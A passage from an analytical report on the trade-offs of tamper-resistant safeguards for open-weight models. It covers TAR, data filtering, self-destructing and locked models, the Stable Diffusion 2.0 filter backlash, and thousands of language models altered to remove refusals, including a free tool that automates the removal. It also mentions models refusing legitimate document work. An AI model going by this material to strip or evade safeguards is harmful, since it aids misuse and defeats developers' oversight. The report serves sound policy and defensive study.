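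Either figure would shrink for a commercial developer. Training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, but filtering that text takes the same amount. For a model with 69 billion parameters, the 0.83 per cent would fall to about 0.08 per cent. A company can also filter a dataset once and train a whole family of models on it, whereas it would have to repeat TAR for every model. This would matter to a developer like Alibaba, which releases Qwen in many sizes.

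### Do stronger defences cost more?

The figures so far come from the people who designed the methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested several post-training defences in the same way. It measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten possible answers, so guessing earns about 10 per cent. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

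The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues published scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the same Llama model without TAR. Part of the loss arose because the TAR model gave no option letter in 22 per cent of its answers, usually writing out the option's text instead, and the automatic marking counted these answers as wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to this in their main text, but when they had another model re-mark the answers, the score rose by only 6 points, to 24 per cent. On either figure, about 20 points of the loss came from wrong answers.

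TAR looks more damaging on the harder test. It preserved about 70 per cent of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU, but only about 40 per cent on MMLU-Pro after re-marking. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model, which could explain some of the difference. But if harder questions do reveal more damage, the filtering results may be too favourable, because O'Brien and colleagues used easier tests.

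One comparison tested TAR and four other defences on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The undefended chat model's harmfulness averaged 0.85 across deliberate attacks and reached 0.88 in the worst case.

| Defence | MMLU-Pro score, per cent | Harmfulness after deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CRL | about 45, unchanged | average 0.85 |
| Booster | down 14 points | average within 0.04 of the undefended model |
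| TAR | from 45 to 18 (24 after re-marking) | worst case 0.76 |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | from 38–46 to 7–9 | average 0.70 or higher |

CRL trains a model to process harmful and harmless requests in clearly different ways. It barely reduced the model's capability and made the model somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning, but it did little against deliberate attacks. TAR gave modest protection but removed much of the model's knowledge. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the model performing no better than random guessing, and attackers could still make it comply with many harmful requests. Booster also greatly reduced capability and gave almost no protection.

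Among these methods, the ones that noticeably hindered attackers also greatly reduced the model's general capability. Some of the protection may result from that damage, since a model that answers ordinary questions poorly will also give less convincing answers to harmful ones. This can't fully explain TAR's results, because in its designers' own tests hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing while general knowledge fell by much less.

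Some of these losses are not inherent to protection. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on CTRL's data mixture without CTRL's special method of preparing the data, the result was just as bad, so the cause was probably the data or the training settings. T-Vaccine's designers judged their method by how well a model performs after a user fine-tunes it, and may not have intended anyone to use the model before that.

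Better settings can also reduce the loss of ability. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR on three models, and the loss shrank in five of the six cases. Booster's loss on the Llama chat model fell from 14 points to 8, and TAR's on the corresponding base model fell from 13 to 7. They selected settings for resistance to a deliberately weak attack, so the smaller losses were a by-product. Selecting for preserved ability as well might reduce the loss further. However, neither defence withstood a full-strength attack with any of the settings.

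Filtering may avoid this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. Both had similarly small effects on general ability, but filtering was far more resistant to tampering. One plausible reason is that a post-training method has to suppress knowledge the model already has by changing weights that also serve other purposes. A filtered model was trained on other text instead, so it has no such knowledge to suppress.

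That conclusion rests mainly on one team's experiments with its own filter. TamperBench covers defences meant to preserve refusals, and Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered models.

### A loss measured in months

The accounting firm chooses among the models available that month, so a loss of ability matters to the firm if it puts the safeguarded model behind the others. One way to judge this is by how long open models of the same size take to improve by the amount lost.

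In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in April 2024, scored about 45 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released a year later, scored 59 per cent. A user could therefore gain about 14 points by switching to the newer model, without needing a new graphics card.

At that rate, TAR's 20-point loss from wrong answers equals about 17 months of progress. Booster's 14-point loss equals a year of progress, and its smaller loss with the better settings equals about seven months. Meta lost most of its share of new derivatives over a similar period, though perhaps not only because of quality. A new model released with TAR would already be about as outdated as Llama 3 was by late 2025.

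The same conversion gives a very different result for filtering. If a competitive model lost 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, as the smaller model did on MMLU under the stricter filter, it would fall about six weeks behind. Most users could not detect such a loss. A score of around 45 per cent on a 560-question test has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the accounting firm's own trial on a few hundred support tickets would be no more precise.

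Even a small loss of capability could lower a developer's place in a public ranking when the leading models are nearly tied. This would be serious if Lambert and Brand's suspicion about slight leads in quality is right.

The conversion depends on one pair of models from different companies, and progress may be faster or slower at other sizes. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, which is only part of what customers want, but it seems to be a reasonable guide to the rest. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 per cent, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

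### Costs the general tests would miss

All these losses were measured on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran some attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but without defences, so they could not measure how much capability a defence would remove at that size. This gap matters because safeguards are probably most important for the largest models.

As models grow, filtering takes up a smaller share of the total computing, but Casper and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example and may therefore need more thorough filtering. The keyword list missed about 2 per cent of the hazardous documents in testing. If a developer trained on 11 trillion tokens of similar text, 20 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, about 20 times as many hazardous documents would get through. A larger model might learn enough from those to make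 the filter useless, and a stricter filter would remove even more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues worked with English text, while a model for an international market would need a filter for every major language.

Averages can also hide heavy losses for a few users. Many of the questions on hazardous biology are about ordinary research. One asks which viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, are good at reaching both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher needs to know. O'Brien and colleagues count a filtered model's 8-point drop on these questions as a success, but for that researcher it is a loss of useful capability. They also tested high-school and college biology, which is closer to a student's needs than a vaccine laboratory's.

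The laboratory could partly compensate by connecting the filtered model to its own library of papers, because the model can still use material supplied in a prompt. But an attacker with the right documents could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevents this unless the attacker also fine-tunes the model. A developer that combined the two methods would gain some protection, but would also stop the laboratory from using its papers this way.

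A narrower filter would spare more legitimate work, but it may not be effective. According to Casper and colleagues, current research suggests that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering domain can produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering out a niche topic does not. A model may work out the missing facts from related material that the filter left in. If so, biologists would lose more capability as the protection became more reliable, though an accounting firm would lose almost nothing.

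The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity. Fixing a security flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, and much of the relevant text consists of bug reports, technical manuals and source code that also teach a model to program. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question because attack and defence skills are so closely connected. TAR's cybersecurity version lost only 7.5 points on MMLU, the least of the three, but Tamirisa and colleagues had excluded the subjects closest to cybersecurity, so the score is weak evidence of the model's value to a programmer. Software engineering is one of the main tests on which open-weight models compete, so a developer that filtered out security-related text could weaken its model in an area customers check first.

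## Do tamper-resistant safeguards make a model harder to fine-tune for legitimate work?

A customer can often compensate for a model that scores a few points lower on a benchmark. The accounting firm could write a more detailed prompt, connect the model to its product manuals, or generate two answers and keep the better one. It has no similar workaround if fine-tuning the model on its support tickets doesn't work. The same problem would hinder the volunteers who make derivatives of a model, which attract many of its other users.

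The kind of difficulty a safeguard adds to fine-tuning matters as much as the amount. If training an adapter takes 30 minutes instead of 10, a firm will hardly notice. But if the adapter never becomes accurate enough, or an engineer needs a week to find training settings that work, the firm will probably pick another model.

Some safeguards try to block only harmful fine-tuning, while others obstruct all fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data leaves the model without certain knowledge but does not directly obstruct fine-tuning.

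### The same operation with different data

Fine-tuning repeats one small update many times:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ, D)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for the training data and L for the model's error on that data. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction of change in the weights that increases the error fastest, so the update moves them the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Someone training a model to help make a weapon runs the same update as the accounting firm, but on different data.

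A safeguard in the weights cannot detect who is training the model or why. It can hinder harmful fine-tuning without hindering legitimate fine-tuning only if the gradients from the two kinds of data push the weights in different directions. That is plausible if the harmful data is weapons instructions and the legitimate data is support tickets. It is much less clear for a vaccine laboratory that trains on papers about how viruses enter cells, or a security company that trains on attack code so that the model can recognise it. If a legitimate user and an attacker train on the same data, no safeguard in the weights could stop one without stopping the other.

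### Blocking only harmful training

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) set out the aim of selective resistance. The model should be no better than an untrained network as a starting point for a harmful task, but remain as useful as before for desired tasks. The method trains the starting weights against simulated fine-tuning on the harmful task, as TAR later did for large language models.

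Henderson and colleagues tested their blocking procedure on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies with gendered pronouns removed. They wanted the model to remain good at identifying each person's profession but become useless for inferring gender. After fine-tuning, it inferred gender about as poorly as a network that started from random weights, and it identified professions better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. They acknowledged that the blocked model had an advantage, because the procedure itself included training on professions. They left open whether such a model could still learn desired tasks that were not included in the procedure. This question is the important one for the accounting firm, because no developer will have included its tickets.

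Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, came closer to answering it. Their method, SEAM, links harmful training to a loss of general ability. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful data and g_o the gradient on ordinary data. After one small step of harmful training, the model's error on ordinary data changes by approximately

−η · (g_h · g_o)

SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for other tasks point in roughly opposite directions. Every step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. An attacker gains little harmful ability from light training, and heavier training breaks the model.

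The formula also shows why neighbouring subjects are a problem. Suppose g_h and g_o have equal length and point in opposite directions, and a legitimate dataset's gradient is a mixture of the two, with a share p of g_h and 1 − p of g_o. The mixture then equals (1 − 2p) · g_o. At p = 0.25, each step improves ordinary ability half as much as it would with ordinary data alone. Above p = 0.5, the legitimate user's training reduces ordinary ability. Real gradients are much messier, but a virology dataset would presumably have a higher p than a set of support tickets.

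Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a protected and an unprotected version of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on four harmless tasks. The protected model scored higher on judging whether film reviews were positive (94.4 per cent against 94.0) and on following open-ended instructions (43.7 against 40.4). It scored lower on sorting news stories by topic (89.7 against 90.0) and on school mathematics problems (17.3 against 18.8). Neither drop suggests a serious loss.

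Training the protected model on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but have harmless answers did not trigger the safeguard. The model's wrongful refusals of safe requests fell from 16 to 8 per cent, and its average on four general tests rose from 50.8 to 52.4. In another experiment, which mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data, general ability stayed at about 51 per cent even when a fifth of the data was harmful, though this result is reported for only one training intensity. A few abusive customer messages among the accounting firm's tickets should therefore not damage the model.

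The evidence is weaker for the vaccine laboratory. Unlike harmless answers to alarming questions, virology papers contain the kind of knowledge that a safeguard might be meant to block. Wang and colleagues also built SEAM from seven categories of harmful material and found that the model still broke down when they trained it intensively on other categories. This breadth makes the safeguard more useful, but it also makes it harder to predict which legitimate datasets would trigger it.

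### One mathematics test on three models

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap for companies that fine-tune models on their own servers for customers. During safety training, the method simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that such a step would make the model answer every prompt with the same repeated word, such as "error". Safety training takes 2.8 times as long, but customers' fine-tuning takes no longer than usual.

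The researchers fine-tuned three models on 500 examples of each of three harmless tasks and compared CTRAP with other defences. The most demanding task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | No special defence | CTRAP | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 10.9 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
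| Gemma2-9B | 50.7 | 53.8 | 43.0 | 56.7 |
| Average | 40.7 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 43.7 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that CTRAP doesn't affect harmless fine-tuning. Average scores with and without it are identical, but Qwen scored 3 points lower with CTRAP and Gemma 3.1 points higher. They tested each model on 1,000 questions, so for scores near 50 or 60 per cent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points. The results are therefore consistent with CTRAP having no effect, but also with it lowering some models' scores by a few points.

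Vaccine, which trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when something disturbs its internal signals, reduced performance more clearly. It lowered Gemma's score by 7.7 points and Llama's already low score by about a third. Yi and colleagues suspect that its adversarial training caused this. The loss was smaller on easier tasks. Vaccine's average was only 2.4 points below the undefended models' on the film-review task and practically equal to theirs on news topics, so a study that used only those tasks would have missed most of the damage.

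On average, the models protected by Booster learned mathematics here at least as well as the undefended ones, even though Hossain and colleagues found that Booster lowered a Llama 3 model's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points. The two teams used different models and settings, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to infer how well a model can be fine-tuned from its score on a general test.

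The training recipe can affect a fine-tuned model's score more than the defence does. Without a defence, Llama-2-7B scored 10.9 per cent on GSM8K in Yi and colleagues' study and 18.8 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study. That gap of almost 8 points is much larger than the effect either team found for its own trap on that model. Yi and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every model, so a customer who chose another rate might see a larger or smaller effect from the safeguard.

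### Obstructing all training

A developer who makes a model resist training on any data doesn't have to separate good data from bad. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues) describes a lock intended to prevent successful training on any downstream task. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory and tests a version called SpecDef.

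The lock exploits a limit on the learning rate. A model's error changes sharply when the weights move in some directions and gently in others, and this sharpness is called curvature. If the learning rate is too high for the direction with the largest curvature, each update overshoots by more than the last and training breaks down. A standard safe choice is a learning rate of η = 1/L, where L is the largest curvature.

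Suppose the largest curvature is 10, so the learning rate η is 0.1. In a direction where the curvature is 1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the best value, and about seven steps halve it. If the developer raises the largest curvature to 100,000, η has to fall to 0.00001, and halving the distance takes about 69,000 steps. In practice the training may not work at all. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have an effect.

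SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. In a few layers, it multiplies the strongest components of the weight matrix by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds a layer that divides them by the same number. The two operations cancel out when the model runs, but during training, any small change to the added layer acts on signals 10,000 times larger than before.

This barely affects someone who only wants to run the model. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on MMLU and three other general tests changed by no more than a point. But when the researchers trained adapters on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the ordinary model took between 193 and 580 steps to reach the target score, depending on the learning rate, while the version with a multiplier of 10,000 broke down within about ten steps at every rate tested.

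Rosati and colleagues tested their method on training that a developer might want to stop, such as restoring deleted biological knowledge or teaching an image generator to produce nudity. Measuring accuracy on a legitimate task would add little, because the method prevents training on all kinds of data, which they list as a limitation. They suggest that later work might limit the resistance to particular data, which would make the safeguard selective and bring back the problem of neighbouring subjects.

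*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin et al., 2026) takes a different approach. A language model alternates between layers that relate words to one another and blocks that process each word's representation separately. The method replaces each of these blocks with a long chain of much thinner layers. A block with 100 million weights, for example, could become 200 layers of 500,000 weights each. The method trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains the whole model to reproduce the original's predictions. This added depth may make further training unstable, and the usual fine-tuning recipes, which the accounting firm relies on, are unlikely to work.

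Sakamoto and colleagues accept that people benefit from fine-tuning open weights, but argue that in some cases the danger of unauthorised changes may outweigh that benefit. Tamper-resistant safeguards could suit a developer that mainly wants people to run its model on their own machines. The developer could also keep a copy without the safeguards and sell fine-tuning as a service. A company that competes through derivatives, as Alibaba does with Qwen, would lose most of the intended benefit of an open release if it added such safeguards.

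### Training a model that lacks knowledge

Nothing in a filtered model's weights should obstruct training on other subjects, so fine-tuning on the accounting firm's tickets should work as well as it would on any other model. This expectation is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found no change in their scores on biothreat questions. They were checking whether harmless training would undo the safeguard, not how well a filtered model learns a new task.

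Users who work in a field that was filtered out of a model's training data have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give an idea of how much training this takes. Using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, they removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters from scratch. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did before any fine-tuning. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a dozen research papers.

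DETER adds active suppression to the filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, it updates the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi consider this a gain in tamper resistance. But a hospital adapting the model to medical work would train on much the same kind of text, so it would also need about 20 times as many tokens.

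Two million tokens is still very little training for a model of this size, and the hospital could probably afford it. A user with a rare speciality or an uncommon language might find it harder to gather enough suitable text. Matching the unfiltered model's predictions of medical text doesn't guarantee equally good answers to medical questions. The suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones on medical question tests even after the researchers trained them well beyond that point.

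The effect on other subjects was smaller. Before any fine-tuning, suppression in the largest model raised the error on medical questions by 4.09 on Glarou and Jaggi's scale, and on biology questions by 0.59. Filtering alone had already raised the biology error by 0.44. On general questions, the error rose by 0.16 with suppression and 0.03 without. A biology laboratory would therefore start from a somewhat weaker model. Fine-tuning might make up the difference, but the main experiments used only medical papers, so they do not show how easily a suppressed model learns biology.

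### What a fair test would measure

The best measure for a customer is the extra cost of reaching the accuracy the customer needs. Henderson and colleagues proposed something similar for attackers, and it works equally well for legitimate users:

extra cost = C_safeguarded(s) / C_ordinary(s) − 1

C is the amount of training a model needs to reach score s. If an ordinary model answers 85 per cent of the accounting firm's test tickets correctly after 300 steps and the safeguarded version needs 450, the safeguard increases C by 50 per cent. If the safeguarded version never reaches 85 per cent, however long it trains, the test should record that separately. Both versions need to come from the same original model, so that the safeguard is the only difference between them.

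Some of the tasks should be hard enough for a loss in performance to show, unlike sorting film reviews. The tasks should also cover subjects close to the one the safeguard blocks. For a biological safeguard, this might mean vaccine design, clinical notes and ordinary cell biology, alongside unrelated work such as accounting or a new language. The safeguard's developers should not have trained it on any of these tasks.

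A fair test would also cover the main ways people adapt models. A safeguard could obstruct adapters more or less than it obstructs full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, needs separate tests. This is because it often takes many more steps than learning from examples, which gives a small instability more time to grow. Some users also merge two derivatives by averaging their weights, and a safeguard that alters the network's structure could prevent this even if ordinary training still worked.

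Each version of the model should receive the same search for good fine-tuning settings. Henderson and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 50 attempts and repeated the whole search six times. The search for legitimate users should be at least as thorough, because a safeguarded model may learn well at an unusual learning rate. The test should also report results with standard recipes, since many small firms will try nothing else. Repeating each run several times would show how often training fails and how much the scores vary by chance.

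None of the studies described here includes a test this broad. Wang and colleagues used four harmless tasks, while Yi and colleagues used three and trained only adapters. Both compared final accuracy but did not measure how much training was needed to reach a target. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench already does much of what is needed, because it fine-tunes many models under many settings, including on harmless data. But it then measures harmfulness and general ability, so a model that had learned nothing from the new data could still score well. Adding a score for the new task would fill the largest gap, and a developer could run such a test on its own model before release for far less than pretraining costs.

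## How have users responded to safeguards they did not want?

Someone who dislikes a safeguard in an open-weight model can use a different model or alter the one they have. Many users of the image generator Stable Diffusion seem to have chosen a different model in late 2022, after its developer filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. Alteration is easier to see with language models, because Hugging Face hosts thousands of copies whose makers have removed the refusals. Users probably responded differently in large part because the filtering was harder to undo than the refusals. If so, a tamper-resistant safeguard might drive away users whom an ordinary one would have kept.

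### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0

In August 2022, Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Its training images came from the web and included a good deal of pornography, and it came with a filter meant to block explicit output. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that anyone who downloaded the model could trivially disable this filter.

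For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI moved the safeguard into the training data by filtering out explicit images. An automatic detector scored each image from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that it was explicit. The model description in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* gives a threshold of 0.1, so the filter discarded even images that the detector rated as probably harmless. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said either children or explicit content had to be removed from an open model, because users could otherwise combine the two on their own computers.

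The company also replaced the text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Earlier versions used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on unpublished data. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, trained on a public collection of web images with far fewer celebrities and artists. Many users had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy painter, to their prompts, but this no longer worked with the new encoder.

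Users protested both changes. *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that "a step back" and "a regression" were among the mildest comments on the main Reddit forum. Other users accused the company of censorship. Unstable Diffusion, a group that made explicit images, planned to break away and crowdfund models without restrictions.

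Some of the anger was based on a disputed claim. The Algorithmic Bridge stated that Stability AI had deliberately removed modern artists' names from the image labels. Mostaque denied this and blamed the change of encoder. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) gives the same explanation. If Mostaque was right, only the loss of explicit content came from the safeguard. But users discovered both losses in the same week, and many thought they came from a single policy of restriction.

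Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model to restore whatever they missed. He thought adding content to a model was much easier than removing it, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that people could top themselves. The Algorithmic Bridge was sceptical because retraining the encoder was expensive and few users had anything like Stability AI's thousands of specialised chips.

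On 7 December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1, which kept the new encoder but weakened the filter on explicit training images. The company said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had listened to its users. It reported that the original filter had improved pictures of buildings, interiors and wildlife but had drastically reduced the number of people in the training data, making good pictures of people harder to produce. Stability AI trained the model for another 55,000 steps with the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98, which removed only images that the detector rated as almost certainly explicit.

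### An exodus that nobody measured

Within days of the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that apps built on Stable Diffusion would not switch to the new version. Nobody appears to have counted how many users tried it and went back, never upgraded, or left for a competitor such as Midjourney. The available figures come from later years and measure other things.

Kamachee and colleagues counted search hits for explicit content and found more than 179,345 for the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion and more than 300,000 for XL, a later and larger model from Stability AI, but only 128 for the 2.x versions. People who wanted explicit images evidently found almost no use for 2.x, but the counts don't show how other users responded. Kamachee and colleagues also caution that factors other than the filter in 2.x may have contributed to the difference.

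Download figures cover all kinds of users. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that versions 1.5 and XL were the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, with 5 million downloads a month between them. Version 1.5 alone had over 3 million, more than two years after its release. Software surely made some of these downloads automatically, but it could have fetched the newer version 2.1 just as easily.

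Most popular derivatives also come from other versions. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined the ten most downloaded models that work without an adapter on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. Most were derivatives of 1.5 or XL. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes two popular derivatives from the first months after the 2.0 release, both built on 1.x models. One was made for photorealism and the other for image quality, so some people with ordinary artistic aims also preferred the older versions.

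Some users did like version 2. In *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a few users ask for that version back because they liked its colours and style. A reply lists the original version 2 page as returning an error, so current download counts from the official pages would be a poor measure of how many people still use it.

These figures suggest that version 2 never became the default, but they do not show that Stability AI lost its users to rivals. Users could reject 2.0 by continuing to use 1.5, which they already had on their computers. Many of them, or people like them, later adopted XL, and the company recovered a large part of its audience. However, staying with the old version undermined the safeguard as much as leaving would have. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, reported in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual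 Abuse Materials* (2024) that models based on 1.5 were still the most popular choice among offenders two years later.

### Was it the filter or the encoder?

Stability AI changed the filter and the encoder together, so nobody can tell how many users objected to each. Many other things also changed across the three versions compared in the table. The technical details come mainly from *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), and the last two rows come from Kamachee and colleagues and Hawkins and colleagues.

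| | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the main image network | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | includes OpenAI's CLIP |
| Training images | public web collection | public web collection, filtered for explicit content | undisclosed |
| Search hits for explicit content | over 179,345 (all 1.x) | 128 (all 2.x) | over 300,000 |
| Monthly downloads, early 2025 | over 3 million | below the other two | about 2 million |

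Version 2.1 comes closest to testing whether the strict filter alone drove users away, because Stability AI relaxed the filter and kept the encoder. If the filter had been the only problem, users should have returned in December 2022. The low standing of 2.1 two years later suggests that they did not, and that the encoder was at least part of the reason. This evidence is weak, though. The relaxed filter still removed adult content, so users who wanted it had no reason to return. Others may have already made up their minds about version 2 or started new projects on 1.5.

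Stable Diffusion XL doesn't settle the question either, because it brought back the old encoder but was also three times as large and trained on different images. Its popularity shows only that users would move to a new version that offered them enough.

Established tools and derivatives probably explain little of the first reaction to version 2, because in November 2022 the original model was only three months old and Civitai had just opened. By the end of 2024, Wagner and Cetinic counted 221,304 adapters and similar add-ons there. A user with a collection of adapters for 1.5 would have had to replace all of them to use 2.1. The early rejection of version 2 may therefore have reinforced itself, as volunteers made adapters for the version other people were using.

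Stability AI could have lost many users over the filter even without changing the encoder, because demand for explicit images is large, though estimates of its size vary widely. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of images on Civitai that the site classed as unsuitable for a general audience rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. That class includes revealing clothing and violence, and the site attracts people who want such images. Hawkins and colleagues found that models whose names advertised sexual content received 9.3 per cent of monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion derivatives on Hugging Face. This figure is probably too low, because makers often hide a model's purpose to comply with a site's rules.

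Stability AI's explanation suggests that the safeguard also gave worse results to people who wanted pictures of clothed adults. These users had no objection to the safeguard's aim, but its false positives affected them, much as the stricter keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested would affect a student of transplant medicine. A developer who assumed that only people seeking forbidden content would leave could badly underestimate how many users would leave.

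### Altered language models

Users who dislike a model's refusals can remove them and keep everything else, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. Financial Times reporters removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of their 2026 article. Most people don't need to do this themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered.

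*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, gives the fullest count of language models that people have deliberately altered to remove refusals. The company searched Hugging Face for such models, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Some merged models and training datasets brought the total to 12,360 entries. An AI model sorted the search results in a single pass and no person checked its accuracy, so all these numbers are approximate.

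Other counts use different definitions, but they all put the number of altered models in the thousands. NPR reported in May 2026, in a story carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with one particular type of alteration, compared with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs cites two academic surveys from 2025 that counted 8,608 and about 11,000 altered models. Before November 2025, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. After a free program automated the work, the average rose to about 338.

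Of these models, 57 per cent were based on models from Western developers and 38 per cent on models from Chinese developers. The rest came from other countries or had no identifiable origin. Llama accounted for 52 per cent of the Western group and Qwen for 80 per cent of the Chinese group, so each was the base for roughly 30 per cent of all the models.

People who want a model without refusals seem mostly to choose whatever is popular, rather than families with weaker safeguards. The Chinese share of models newly altered to remove refusals was 1 per cent in early 2024, when Qwen's share of all new derivatives was also 1 per cent. The Chinese share reached 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and then varied between 43 and 51 per cent. If Qwen supplied four-fifths of the Chinese share throughout, it accounted for about 34 to 41 per cent of newly altered models in the later period. Lambert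 and Brand put its share of all new derivatives at 40 per cent or more. 10a Labs also concludes that people alter Qwen mainly because it is widely used.

A developer whose popular model has ordinary refusals benefits when others release copies without them. A hobbyist annoyed by Qwen's refusals can use an altered copy that comes in the same sizes and works with the same software. If its maker tags it properly, the copy also adds to Qwen's derivative count on Hugging Face. Alibaba can therefore offer businesses a model that declines dangerous requests without losing users who dislike the refusals.

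### How large is the demand?

Altered versions appear to be a small share of Qwen derivatives. If Qwen's share was the same for every kind of entry, about 3,760 of the 12,360 altered entries were versions of Qwen. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, so altered versions made up about 3 per cent, or about 1 per cent without the repackaged copies, merges and datasets.

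Downloads give a similar result. The maker of one program for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to create over 3,500 models since its release in late 2025, and that these had received 13 million downloads by May 2026. Nobody seems to have checked either figure, and he has an interest in reporting high ones. Lambert and Brand recorded about 769 million downloads for Llama and Qwen combined over a different but overlapping six months, and 13 million would be about 1.7 per cent of that.

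The percentage could be too high or too low. People download many open-weight models besides Llama and Qwen, and counting those would lower it. But the same program produced only a little over half of the newly altered models in those months, so the total for all altered models should be higher. If the other altered models were equally popular, the share would be about 3.1 per cent. A few per cent seems a reasonable estimate, but it measures downloads, not use.

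Little is known about who these users are, because the models run on their own computers. The best clues come from software that others have built around altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

- General chatbots made up 37 per cent.
- Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each.
- Erotic role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 applications, or about 6 per cent.

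The company classified a quarter of all the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Some of these users have plausible reasons for wanting a model that never refuses. A program that sorts thousands of legal documents, for instance, may fail if the model declines to read one that describes a crime. People interviewed by NPR mentioned security research and police exercises. NPR also described a supporter of the Islamic State who claimed to have used an altered model to research an attack.

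There is also some commercial demand for altered models. One AI company commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model and sells access to it, and volunteers have since made 73 repackaged copies. The accounting firm has little reason to look for an altered model unless its own keeps refusing to discuss suspicious invoices. Most businesses that build on open-weight models are probably more like the accounting firm than the role-players.

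### When users cannot remove the safeguard

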